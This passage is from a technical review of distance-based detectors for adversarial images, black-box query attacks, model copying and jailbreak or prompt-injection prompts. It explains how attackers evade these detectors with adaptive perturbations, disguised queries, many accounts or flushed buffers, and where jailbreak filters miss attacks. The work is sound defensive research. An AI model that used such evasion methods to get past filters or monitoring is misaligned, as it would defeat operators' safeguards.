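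The defence lowers detection performance on unaltered photographs by at most 2.4 points, but an adaptive attacker still brings the detector close to chance on MPDD. These figures may also overstate the defence's robustness. On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the attack that ignored the defence, even though an adaptive attacker could have reused that attack's alterations. A better adaptive attack therefore exists for VisA, and perhaps for the other two benchmarks.

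Khan and Krawczyk compare their detector with PatchGuard, which trains its own encoder to resist attacks and uses all the flawless training photographs. Under the same limit of 8/255, PatchGuard had an AUROC of 68.3% on MVTec-AD, 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD. Khan and Krawczyk count MVTec-AD as a win for the neighbour detector, at 76.2%, but that is its AUROC against an attacker unaware of the defence. Against the adaptive attacker it scored 67.1%, slightly behind PatchGuard, and it was well behind on the other two datasets. PatchGuard did worse on unaltered MVTec-AD photographs, with an AUROC of 92.7% compared with 97.7%.

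### Large changes that neighbour distance doesn't flag

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) allows a direct comparison of local and global detectors. Borji altered photographs so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, while the classifier still gave the original label with high confidence. In a pilot with five people, the participants' accuracy on the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images was 8%, compared with 100% for the classifier. A detector should flag such images because they look like coloured noise.

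Borji tested several detectors on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, each with a threshold that flagged about 5% of ordinary images. The adaptive attacker also tried to keep the Mahalanobis distance low in one or two layers. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector flagged.

| | Attacker ignores detectors | Attacker targets final features | Attacker targets two layers |
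|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, earlier layer | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Neighbour distance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier's prediction stayed the same for all the altered images in the table. The attacker didn't need the detector's exact parameters, because a Mahalanobis detector fitted to different training images also flagged none of the adapted images.

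Mahalanobis distance caught nearly all the images from an attacker who did not try to evade it, but neighbour distance caught none of them. Borji explains that the altered images' feature vectors still pointed in much the same direction as those of training images. Mahalanobis distance can flag such images because it scales each deviation by how much the features normally vary.

Borji concludes that feature-distance detectors in general fail against adaptive attackers. The experiment behind this conclusion provides no evidence either way for neighbour distance, since that detector failed before anyone tried to evade it. Khan and Krawczyk's attack is better evidence, because their neighbour detector worked well until they attacked it.

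The success of Mahalanobis distance also depended on the network. With a small vision transformer, it flagged at most 50% of the images from the attacker who didn't try to evade it. The per-class version seemed robust because its threshold was badly calibrated. With the threshold set on its own training images, it flagged every adapted image, but also 77% of ordinary images that it hadn't been fitted to.

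Borji's attack sets a minimum size for the change and no maximum, so a guarantee that covers only small changes doesn't apply to it. This probably explains why adversarial training didn't help. When Borji repeated the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the share flagged by Mahalanobis distance again fell from 100% to 0%.

### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial training can help a great deal against small changes, but it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Sitawarin and Wagner tested a neighbour vote on CIFAR-10 using features from an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially trained one. The attacker knew the network and the stored set, and could change each image by a limited Euclidean distance.

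| Accuracy of the neighbour vote | Ordinary features | Adversarially trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.01% | 79.45% |
| Changes up to 0.5 | 0.12% | 74.47% |
| Changes up to 1 | 0.01% | 63.70% |
| Changes up to 1.5 | 0.01% | 51.51% |

Adversarial training lowered the encoder's accuracy on unaltered images by 13.6 points. If attacks are rare, this loss can outweigh the added robustness. For example, if 1% of images were altered by up to 0.5, the ordinary features would give higher overall accuracy, about 92% compared with 79%. The adversarially trained encoder may still be the better choice if each successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

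Neighbour search did not make the ordinary network more robust. The average change needed to fool the neighbour vote was 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the network's own classifier. With adversarial training, the averages were 2.30 for the vote and 1.24 for the classifier, but the attacks again differed, so the gain may be overstated.

### Training a detector to resist attacks

Training a classifier to label a dog correctly under every permitted change to the image doesn't necessarily prevent an attacker from altering an image of a tractor so that it passes as a pet, because the training doesn't cover changes to tractors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues demonstrate this with points in a plane. A network trained on altered in-distribution (ID) points resisted attacks on those points but accepted some altered out-of-distribution (OOD) points, and the reverse was true when they trained it on altered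 OOD points.

Several methods therefore add OOD photographs to the training data. Outlier exposure, the simplest, trains the network to divide its confidence evenly among the classes when it gets an OOD photograph. ATOM also trains on altered OOD photographs. ALOE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, alters both the ID and the OOD training photographs in the way that most increases the network's error.

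HALO, the 2025 method, separates accuracy from stability. For each ID photograph x with label y, the main terms of its loss are

error on x + β × largest change in output between x and x + δ,

where δ can be any permitted alteration. For an OOD photograph, the error is the gap between the network's output and equal confidence in every class. Raising β makes the output more stable under attack but lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. A further term discourages the network from ignoring changes that are larger than the permitted ones, since these may show that the image really belongs to another class.

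Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested these methods on a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and six OOD datasets. The attacker knew the detector and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six OOD datasets and includes TRADES, which trains a classifier to resist attacks.

| | Unaltered | OOD made to look ID | ID made to look OOD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
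| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 35.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

Outlier exposure works very well on unaltered images but fails under attack. ATOM protects only against the kind of attack it trains on, as in the experiment with points in a plane. TRADES fits that experiment less well, because it resists attacks on OOD images about as well as ALOE does, so robustness to one kind of attack can carry over at least partly to the other on real images.

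On unaltered images, HALO's AUROC is 5.5 points lower than that of outlier exposure. The gap is larger for near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, HALO's AUROC was 83.4%, compared with 90.6% for outlier exposure. Despite robust training, HALO's AUROC on this pair fell to 67.5% when the attacker altered the OOD images and to 48.9%, about chance, when the attacker altered both in-distribution and OOD images.

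All of these detectors score the classifier's output instead of using a stored set. An operator could measure neighbour distance in the features of a network trained this way, but the loss controls only the output. The features could still move a long way in directions that have little effect on the output, which would change the neighbour distance.

### Certified bounds

An operator who wants a guarantee against every possible small change can limit the encoder's magnification to L = 1. A rejected query then stays rejected under any change shorter than r_k − τ. The corresponding length for a nearest-neighbour classifier is (b − a)/2, where a and b are the distances to the nearest examples of the predicted class and of any other class. The detector's formula has no division by two because the attacker can change only the distance r_k, not the threshold τ, while a change to the classifier's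 input can affect both a and b.

With τ = 0.60, a query at distance 0.85 stays rejected after any change shorter than 0.25. To extend that guarantee to changes shorter than 0.40, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.45. This adds false alarms, because the detector then also rejects every ID input at a distance between 0.45 and 0.60.

Limiting L doesn't ensure a useful guarantee, because an encoder that never stretches distances may still shrink them. In Sitawarin and Wagner's certified digit classifier, the guaranteed length averaged 0.96 in raw pixels, 0.86 after the first layer and 0.39 at the narrowest layer, while accuracy rose from 96.8% to 97.5%. Each layer brought digits of different classes closer together, which reduced b − a. When they attacked the first-layer version, the changes they found had an average length of 1.82, about twice the guarantee. The true minimum lies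 between the two figures, since the bound is loose and the attack doesn't always find the smallest change.

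## Detecting attacks from a series of similar queries

Most of the attackers described so far knew the network's weights and could compute how to change an image. An attacker who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers and has to find the right change by trial and error. This usually takes thousands of nearly identical queries, which a service can notice if it stores past queries. Here a small distance to the nearest stored query is the warning sign, as it is with a store of known attack prompts, but this store contains whatever users have sent.

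### Why the queries are nearly identical

Suppose the service reports its confidence f in a label. To find out how a change in direction u affects it, the attacker sends x and x + σu and computes

[f(x + σu) − f(x)] / σ.

This approximates the slope at x only if σ is small, so the two queries must be almost the same. Each pair gives the slope in one direction, and an image has thousands of directions.

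If the service returns only a label, the attacker needs even more queries. The NES attack then estimates the confidence from the share of random nearby images that get the label. By default it tries four directions with 50 nearby images each, or 200 queries per step. The Boundary attack starts with an image of the class the attacker wants and moves it towards the original photograph in small steps, keeping only those that leave the label unchanged.

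Some attackers don't need a series of similar queries. They can craft an adversarial example on their own model and hope that it also fools the service. If any misclassified image will do, they can send ordinary photographs until one gets the wrong label, which takes about 13 tries on average when the classifier is 92% accurate.

### Stateful detection

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a buffer of each account's recent queries. An encoder turns every query into a vector of 256 numbers, and the detector computes the new query's mean distance to the k = 50 nearest queries in the buffer. If the mean is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears the buffer.

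They trained the encoder to place an image close to slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies of itself and far from other images. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if these arrived as queries in random order. The threshold that gives this rate rises steeply until k reaches about 50, then levels off. A higher threshold helps the defender because the attacker has to spread the queries farther apart.

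The table gives results on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker loses an account with each alarm.

| | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, random brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, altered by an autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack prepared on a local copy | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

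The detector needs 50 queries in the buffer before it can test another, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. For the Boundary attack's 14,720 queries, the maximum is about 288 alarms, and the detector raised nearly that many.

In the third and fourth rows, the attacker knows about the detector and disguises each query without changing its likely label. The autoencoder was the most effective disguise because Chen and colleagues trained it to produce very different versions of the same image. A detector using their encoder still raised 97 alarms, compared with 12 for one that measured distance in pixels. These averages appear to cover only successful attacks, so the attacker would lose more accounts to failed attempts.

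In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) used the same method against people who steal computing power. Their attacker searches for a frame of pixels that makes an object classifier sort medical images placed inside the frame. Finding a frame for skin lesions took 51,480 queries and set off 980 alarms, 97% of the maximum possible. When the attacker first prepared the frame on another network, the attack reached almost the same accuracy with 4,680 queries and set off 78 alarms. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

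### How k, buffer size and extra accounts affect detection

Suppose an attacker sends ten queries that are all 0.2 apart, while unrelated images are 5 apart. The detector flags a query if its mean distance to the k nearest stored queries is below 1.

| | Attack queries flagged |
|---|---|
| k = 1, buffer cleared after each alarm | 5 |
| k = 3, buffer cleared after each alarm | 2 |
| k = 3, buffer never cleared | 7 |
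| k = 3, four accounts with separate buffers | 0 |
| k = 3, four accounts with one shared buffer, never cleared | 7 |

With k = 3, the fourth query is the first that can be compared with three earlier ones, and its mean distance to them is 0.2. If the service clears the buffer after each alarm, it flags only the fourth and eighth queries. With k = 1, the service catches the second query, but it also flags anyone who uploads the same photograph twice.

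Four accounts can evade separate buffers because none of them needs to send more than three attack queries. With k = 50, the average Boundary attack would need 295 accounts to evade them, about as many as it would lose to alarms. Separate buffers therefore work only if accounts are expensive.

An attacker can also hide attack queries among ordinary ones. Suppose the buffer holds the last six queries, k is 3, and the attacker sends two unrelated images after each attack query. When a new attack query arrives, the buffer contains only two earlier ones, so the mean distance to its three nearest neighbours is (0.2 + 0.2 + 5)/3 = 1.8, and it passes. A buffer of nine would contain three earlier attack queries, and the detector would catch the next one.

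Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of avoiding every alarm by flushing the buffer, assuming the attacker always knew when an alarm was about to occur. For the attack with 97 alarms, flushing a 10,000-query buffer before each alarm would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at Google's prices at the time, compared with $20 for the best attack on an undefended service. If the buffer instead kept every query for 100 hours, the attack would take over a year.

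### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, objected that closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who has many. Their detector compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects the query if it is suspicious. To make this fast, it looks for matching hashes, which are short codes computed from parts of the image, instead of measuring distances.

1. Round the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide.
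2. Write the values in a single row and take every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for large photographs).
3. Turn each run into a hash, using a secret random value called a salt.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. These form the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier query.

This is a nearest-neighbour test with k = 1, in which closeness is the number of matching hashes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs. If an attacker changes every value by one level, about one value in 50 moves into another bin. A run of 20 then stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about 33 of the 50 hashes still match and the detector flags the query. (This assumes that the values are spread evenly and independently over the bins.)

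Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image datasets. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although detecting the Boundary attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged between 69% and 99.6% of the queries in each attack, while the 2019 detector flagged less than 2%. Attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded against the 2019 detector 78% to 100% of the time. That detector clears its buffer after each alarm, so it can't flag more than one query in 51, and the 2% figure is less bad than it sounds. But the low rate is still a weakness if new accounts are easy to get, since the other 50 queries all get useful answers.

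Blacklight also has to clear its store eventually. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes when the store is next cleared. With daily clearing, the fastest attack would take about three years.

### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Someone who wants to copy a model also sends a series of queries and trains the copy on the answers. One method creates new queries from old ones by changing each pixel by a fixed step η in the direction that most increases the copy's error. For a digit image with 784 pixels and η = 0.1, the Euclidean distance between an old query and the new one is at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

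In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) look at how such distances are distributed. They expect the distances between one client's ordinary queries to roughly follow a normal distribution, as distances between random points do. Artificial queries can instead produce a cluster of distances near one value, such as 2.8, alongside the more varied distances between real images. The detector computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well, and raises an alarm if the fit is poor. Unlike stateful detection, it can therefore react to queries that are unusually far apart as well as unusually close.

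Juuti and colleagues report that their method detected all earlier copying attacks without false alarms. However, *D-ADD* (2025), which presents a later defence, points out that the method assumes a malicious account mixes queries from clearly different distributions. An attacker who copies a model using only natural photographs may not do this. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker can insert dummy queries to make the distances look normal. An honest client who sends both close-up scans and street scenes could also trigger a false alarm, because two kinds of image can produce two clusters of distances.

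### The detection trade-off theorem

Raising the distance threshold τ catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive an upper limit on how many attack queries a detector can catch at a given rate of false matches. Their detector flags a query if its features are within τ of those of an earlier query. They assume that the encoder scales every distance by a factor between K_L and K_U, and that the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to each pixel value.

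If the detector catches x + δ by comparing it with x, their features are at most τ apart, so the noise can't be longer than τ/K_L. Now let α be the probability that two natural images match by accident, and M the mean distance between natural images. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction M K_U/τ of natural pairs can be farther apart than τ/K_U. Every pair that doesn't match is at least that far apart, which gives

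τ ≤ K_U M / (1 − α).

Combining the two steps gives the theorem:

detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M / (1 − α).

The limit falls as the attacker's noise grows and rises with the permitted rate of false matches, but it is very loose. For an image with 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about β√3072 ≈ 55β. With M = 20 and K_U = K_L, the theorem therefore allows nearly perfect detection until β reaches about 0.36, more than a third of the full range of pixel values. Raising α from 0.1% to 1% only moves the limit on ‖δ‖ from 20.02 to 20.2.

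Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and another hash-based detector, PIHA, on up to a million natural images per dataset. Catching a larger share of the attack queries always meant more false matches, and both detectors did poorly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01. But larger noise also makes the attacker's slope estimate less accurate and the next step less useful.

The rate α applies to a single pair of images, but a service compares each query with its whole store. If one pair in a million matches by accident and the store holds a million images, an ordinary query has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, assuming the matches are independent. A larger store therefore needs a stricter threshold.

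### The pattern of answers over time

Later attackers adapted their queries to get past similarity checks. Lowering the similarity needed for an alarm catches more of these queries but also flags more harmless ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check that uses the model's answers.

The first phase groups similar queries using hashes, as Blacklight does, but rounds the pixel values partly at random to make the result harder to predict. Once a group has 15 queries, the second phase takes the model's label for the first query and lists the probability the model gave that label on each query, in order. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. Stills from a security camera may be just as similar, but Lee and colleagues expect their probabilities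 to vary without a pattern.

The detector looks for a pattern using the Ljung–Box test, which is based on the correlation between each value and earlier ones. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5 for the sequence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, but 0.01 for the same numbers in the order 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8. The detector flags a group if the test's p-value is below 0.025.

The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet. Each sequence had 50 images. The tuned version of Blacklight used settings chosen for the best overall accuracy.

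| | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The second phase helps with harmless repetition, although noisy copies are an easy test because the noise in each image was independent. Images from a camera filming a sunset might be a harder test, since the model's confidence could drift for hours.

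When Lee and colleagues hid attacks in a longer stream of ImageNet photographs and camera stills, the false-positive rate averaged 6%. They define this rate in two ways, so it could be the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged or the share of its alarms that were false. If it is the share of harmless queries, a busy service would face many false alarms. Their adaptive attack failed to produce an adversarial example within 50,000 queries, but they tested it only against the first phase. Nobody has yet shown how well the second phase works against an attacker who tries to disguise the drift.

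### Storage, privacy and ordinary users

Storing past queries takes fairly little space. Chen and colleagues' 2019 method keeps 512 bytes per query, so a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 GB. A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 GB for a million queries. Search time is a bigger obstacle for the 2019 method, because it grows with the number of stored queries. Approximate search would be faster, but it could miss a neighbour and let an attack through. Blacklight looks up its hashes in a table, which takes about the same time however many queries are stored.

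Storing users' images would risk their privacy more than storing features or hashes, which is one reason Chen and colleagues give for using an encoder. Hashes are hard to turn back into images, but anyone with the salt and the stored hashes can still check whether a particular image was submitted. If all accounts share one store, a user whose first upload is rejected as a near-copy can also infer that someone else recently sent almost the same image.

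Users whose queries are naturally alike remain the hardest problem. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the 2019 tests applies to a stream of different photographs, not to neighbouring slices of one scan uploaded by a doctor. Even a customer who sends 10,000 unrelated photographs could set off up to about ten alarms, which is far too many if each alarm closes the account. Rejecting single queries, as Blacklight does, is less drastic, but it would still make the service nearly useless for a security camera. The operator could exempt such customers, but attackers would then have good reason to pose as them.

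## Nearest-neighbour screening of prompts to language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training would normally make it refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it instead of the user's instructions. Many services put a filter in front of the model to catch both. A nearest-neighbour filter can compare each prompt with known attacks, with a mix of harmful and harmless examples, or with normal prompts only.

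### Matching a prompt against stored attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested whether a store of English attacks could protect a model in other languages, where safety training often works less well. In one test without a filter, the small model Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 14 of 500 unsafe English prompts and to between 36 and 214 of the same prompts in translation.

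They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public dataset and removed duplicates, malformed entries and very short ones. They kept a prompt only if at least one of two trained guard models also classified it as unsafe, which left 13,811. A multilingual encoder, BGE-M3, turns each prompt into a unit-length vector of 1,024 numbers. The score of a query with vector f is its largest cosine similarity to any stored vector c,

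s = max f·c,

and the filter blocks the query if s is at least τ. Because the vectors have unit length, this is the same as blocking a query with a small r_1. A similarity of 0.79, for instance, corresponds to a distance of 0.65. The filter doesn't translate anything, because the encoder already places a sentence close to its translations.

Alanova and colleagues tested the filter on four datasets, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts the filter caught with its threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless ones.

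| Source of the test prompts | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the store | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| A prompt-injection dataset | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The filter works well on the prompt-injection dataset, where most attacks follow familiar templates and translation lowers its performance by 4 to 13 points. JailbreakBench and Aegis contain more varied requests, many of which use no template. On Aegis, the filter misses over 90% of unsafe prompts in every language. Its performance therefore depends much more on whether an attack resembles a stored one than on the attack's language.

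The 25.6% result is surprising because those test prompts come from the same dataset as the stored ones. The harmless prompts in that dataset probably resemble the unsafe ones too. To catch 78.0% of the unsafe English prompts, the filter had to flag 28.4% of the harmless ones.

Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models and report that it cut successful attacks on this dataset by an average of 96.2%. In one Russian test, only 8 of 500 unsafe prompts got past the filter, because the five attacks that still succeeded made up 62.5% of those that got through. To block 98% of attacks, the filter must have used a much looser threshold than a filter that blocks about a quarter. In a separate test on the same dataset, catching 98.1% of unsafe English prompts meant flagging 80.1% of harmless ones, which would make a chatbot useless. On Aegis, the filter reduced successful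 attacks by only 18.6%.

The threshold doesn't carry over well between datasets. Alanova and colleagues propose 0.66 for all languages, but on the store's dataset they needed 0.79 to keep false alarms on English prompts near 1%. An operator would have to set the threshold using harmless prompts from the service's own users.

When attacks are rare, even a filter that matches the best figure in the table will raise mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches 91.9% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts, it will raise about 11 false alarms for every attack it catches.

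### Unfamiliar attacks and harmless look-alikes

The filter blocks only prompts that are close to a stored one, so it misses attacks whose subject and form are both new. It also blocks some harmless prompts, because text encoders represent prompts largely by subject, and a difference in intent may barely change the vector.

Suppose the store contains a request for help with stealing a car. A worried owner's question about how thieves steal cars might have a similarity of 0.75 to that request, while a harmful request on a subject the store doesn't cover might have 0.55. A threshold of 0.7 would block the owner's question and accept the harmful request. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful request would also block the owner's question.

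At a fixed threshold, a larger store catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Alanova and colleagues found that, on prompts translated into Chinese with Google Translate, a quarter of the store caught 74.4% of attacks and flagged 32.0% of harmless prompts, while the full store caught 88.6% and flagged 52.4%.

The larger store may not separate attacks from harmless prompts any better than the quarter-size one. At two stricter thresholds, the full store caught 72.3% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 29.4%, and 78.5% with a rate of 36.4%. The quarter-size store's result lies almost exactly on the line between these two points. More examples of the same kind therefore seem to add little, and an operator would probably gain more from storing a few attacks of a new kind.

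Prompt injections are also harder to detect in long documents, because a single vector for a ten-page report may barely reflect one injected sentence. The filter can score each passage separately, as PatchCore does with image patches, but every extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm.

### A store that updates itself

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that combines a store of attacks with a language model, which examines anything that doesn't match an attack in the store.

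1. Compare the prompt with known jailbreaks, compute a score from the three most similar, and block the prompt if the match is close.
2. Otherwise, have an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini compare the prompt with summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers.
3. If the prompt passes, let the protected model answer, then compare the answer with stored examples of harmful answers.
4. If the answer check catches an attack that the prompt checks missed, save the prompt as a candidate for the store.

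In tests on more than 1,400 harmful prompts with three protected models, the method caught 93.1% to 94.0% of the attacks. Llama Guard 4, a trained guard model from Meta, caught 69.1% to 73.1%. PromptGuard, a small trained filter that examines only the prompt, caught 52.9% to 59.4%, and OpenAI's moderation system caught 33.2% to 39.6%.

Part of the system's lead over Llama Guard 4 may come from different thresholds. Chang and colleagues' F1 scores combine results on attacks and on 1,000 harmless prompts. Working backwards from these scores gives a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5% for their system and almost zero for Llama Guard 4. The harmless prompts were also fairly easy to classify, since ChatGPT wrote them as safe instructions, with 100 rewritten as role-play.

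The system caught every attack that used either of two well-known fixed templates. This is unsurprising, since its store was built from widely used jailbreak datasets, which probably contain the same templates. It caught between 70% and 91% of attacks from two methods that use a language model to repeatedly revise the prompt, which was still better than the other guards.

Chang and colleagues also started the system without its initial stores and let it learn from attacks it had missed. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after an average of about 90 attack prompts, with no training. But an attack adds to the store only if the answer check flags the resulting answer as harmful.

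Automatic updates carry a risk of poisoning. If a harmless prompt enters a store of attacks, the filter blocks similar harmless prompts, rather than letting attacks through as it would with a poisoned store of good examples. The prototype also collects prompts from popular public datasets without human review, so someone could deliberately cause false alarms by adding mislabelled prompts to one of those datasets.

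### Harmful and harmless prototypes

A filter that also stores harmless examples can accept the worried car owner's question if it is closer to other harmless questions than to any attack. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) presents such a filter that stores very few vectors.

They first fine-tune a sentence encoder so that prompts with the same label (harmful or harmless) lie closer together than prompts with different labels. For a batch of pairs, the loss is

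log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)]),

where s_p is the cosine similarity of a pair with the same label, s_n is that of a pair with different labels, λ is a constant, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two kinds of pair. The program then divides the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, does the same with the harmless ones, and keeps only the mean of each cluster, called a prototype. If a query's cosine distance is d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b to the nearest harmless one, its score is

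1 / (1 + exp[(d_h − d_b)/T]),

where the temperature T is a constant chosen on validation data. With T = 0.1, a question at distance 0.25 from the nearest harmful prototype and 0.15 from the nearest harmless one scores 0.27, so the filter would normally accept it.

The score depends only on the difference between the two distances. A strange prompt at distance 0.9 from both prototypes scores 0.5, the same as an ambiguous prompt at distance 0.1 from both. Like the trust score, this method doesn't show whether a query is unlike everything in memory. With at most 24 prototypes, it is also closer to an eager global model than to a true neighbour search.

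Qiu and Li compared the prototypes with a logistic classifier trained on the same fine-tuned features. BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and the other two datasets contain prompts.

| AUROC | Prototypes | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 98.60% | 98.74% |
| WildJailbreak | 99.00% | 99.06% |
| BeaverTails | 87.72% | 89.38% |

The prototypes come close because the fine-tuned encoder has already separated most of the prompts. Fine-tuning raised the prototypes' accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points, depending on the dataset. Qiu and Li add that the prototypes need 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples because they don't use the classifier's separate training set. This may overstate the saving, since a classifier trained only on the smaller set might have done as well.

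The prototype filter's AUROC was 17 to 31 points higher than Llama Guard 3's on all four datasets tested. The comparison is uneven, however, because the filter was adapted to each dataset while Llama Guard was used as released. Moving the filter between datasets without further training gives a fairer test. Over 12 such moves, it missed an average of 26.1% of harmful inputs and flagged 32.6% of harmless ones, an accuracy of roughly 71%. Llama Guard's accuracy on WildJailbreak was also 71%, so the filter's lead could largely disappear on prompts from a new source.

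The classifier transferred slightly worse, with accuracy 1.6 points lower on average. It missed fewer harmful inputs (16.7%) but flagged more harmless ones (47.3%).

The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of a conversation. If a filter has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, independently of the others, it flags about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations at least once. Qiu and Li tested this on conversations that spread an attack over several messages. When the prototype filter scored each message separately, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations. Scoring each message together with all the user's earlier ones reduced this to 22.0% and the share of missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. The classifier flagged every conversation, harmless or not, because its threshold came from complete prompts and didn't suit partial ones.

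### Neighbour ranks across layers

A text encoder takes only the prompt as input, but an operator who runs the language model can also use its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a jailbreak's hidden states tend to lie near those of openly harmful requests in some layers and move towards those of harmless prompts in later ones. This makes sense, since a successful jailbreak gets the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable.

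Their detector stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by distance from the query and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the mean rank is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, it is 25.5. The detector lists the mean ranks for all layers, and an isolation forest fitted to the lists of harmless prompts flags queries whose lists are unusual. Deep k-nearest neighbours also compares the labels of neighbours across layers, but it uses them to choose a class.

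Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. The average AUROC was between 92.3% and 95.3%, compared with between 83.7% and 85.5% for SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt.

They also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The neighbour-rank detector then caught 95% of one kind of jailbreak and flagged 2% of the dangerous-sounding prompts. SelfDefend caught 99% but flagged 55%, and adding such prompts to its training data only reduced its false alarms to 26%.

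These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the stored set and the test prompts share sources. A quarter of the stored harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, which also supplied the dangerous-sounding test prompts. Some of the stored harmful prompts come from AdvBench, which Zhang and colleagues also used to make the jailbreaks. When they built the stored set from other combinations of datasets, the average AUROC on Llama 2 was 88.0%, compared with about 94% for the standard set. The average AUROC also varied with the outlier detector. On three of the attacks, it was 93.8% with an isolation forest, 87.8% with a one-class support vector machine and 81.4% with principal component analysis.

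### Results under adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who know the model and the detector and optimise against both. Four rival detectors, which use hidden states or gradients, caught between 38% and 83% of the ordinary version of the attack, but at most 28% of the adaptive version on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna, another open model.

The neighbour-rank detector was much more robust. It caught 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2, compared with 95% of ordinary ones, and 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. The adaptive attacks both evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% of the time on Vicuna. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 84% of the time, unless the service also detected the repeated attempts, as in stateful detection.

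The real figures could be worse, because Zhang and colleagues designed these attacks themselves. Ranks, like the vote in deep k-nearest neighbours, have no useful gradient, so the attacks had to optimise a substitute. Attacks that use a better substitute might succeed more often. The 76% figure won't be reliable until independent researchers have tried to lower it.

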